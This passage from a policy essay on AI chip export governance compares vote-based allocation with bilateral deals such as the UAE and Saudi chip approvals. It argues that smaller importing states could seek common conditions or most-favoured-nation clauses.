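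Importing states can reply that they already trade favours for chips, though they don't yet have votes to offer. The regime could still make votes harder to trade for chips by setting allowances with a published formula and requiring a larger majority to change it. It could not stop states from trading votes for aid, arms or investment, as they also do in other international bodies.

### What bilateral deals leave to small states

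The most practical objection is that large buyers already have influence and do not need a vote. In March 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later the two countries announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and preliminary terms would reportedly let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That November the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. A GB300 is at least twice as fast as an H100, so either approval alone exceeded the Diffusion Rule's usual three-year national cap.

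A deal like this has advantages over a vote. It can provide a definite number of chips, and the two governments can fit the security conditions to a particular data centre. The supplier keeps control and gets something in return. For the Emirates, one vote among twenty would probably have been worth much less than the deal.

Few countries can pay that price. The Emirati promise averages $140 billion a year, roughly Kenya's annual economic output. Other buyers may not know what the Emirates received, because governments rarely publish the full terms. Even the Emirates waited six months between the announcement in Abu Dhabi and the November approvals, reportedly in part because Washington was waiting for progress on the promised investments.

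Separate deals also let the supplier play buyers off against each other. If Thailand refuses an American demand to inspect customer records, Malaysia can accept it and win the data centre. The four South-East Asian countries in the November rule could limit this by agreeing on common conditions before any of them negotiates. Each would then have to resist the temptation to make its own deal, which would be strongest for Singapore because it already has the best access to American officials.

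Smaller states could ask for a most-favoured-nation clause, as in many trade agreements. If the United States promised the Emirates licence decisions within 30 days, or written reasons for refusals, Kenya would automatically get the same. The clause could cover procedures and security conditions without promising Kenya the same number of chips. Washington might still resist, because every such concession to a rich buyer would then apply to all the others. But it would keep control over quantities, and Kenya would get better treatment than it could negotiate alone.
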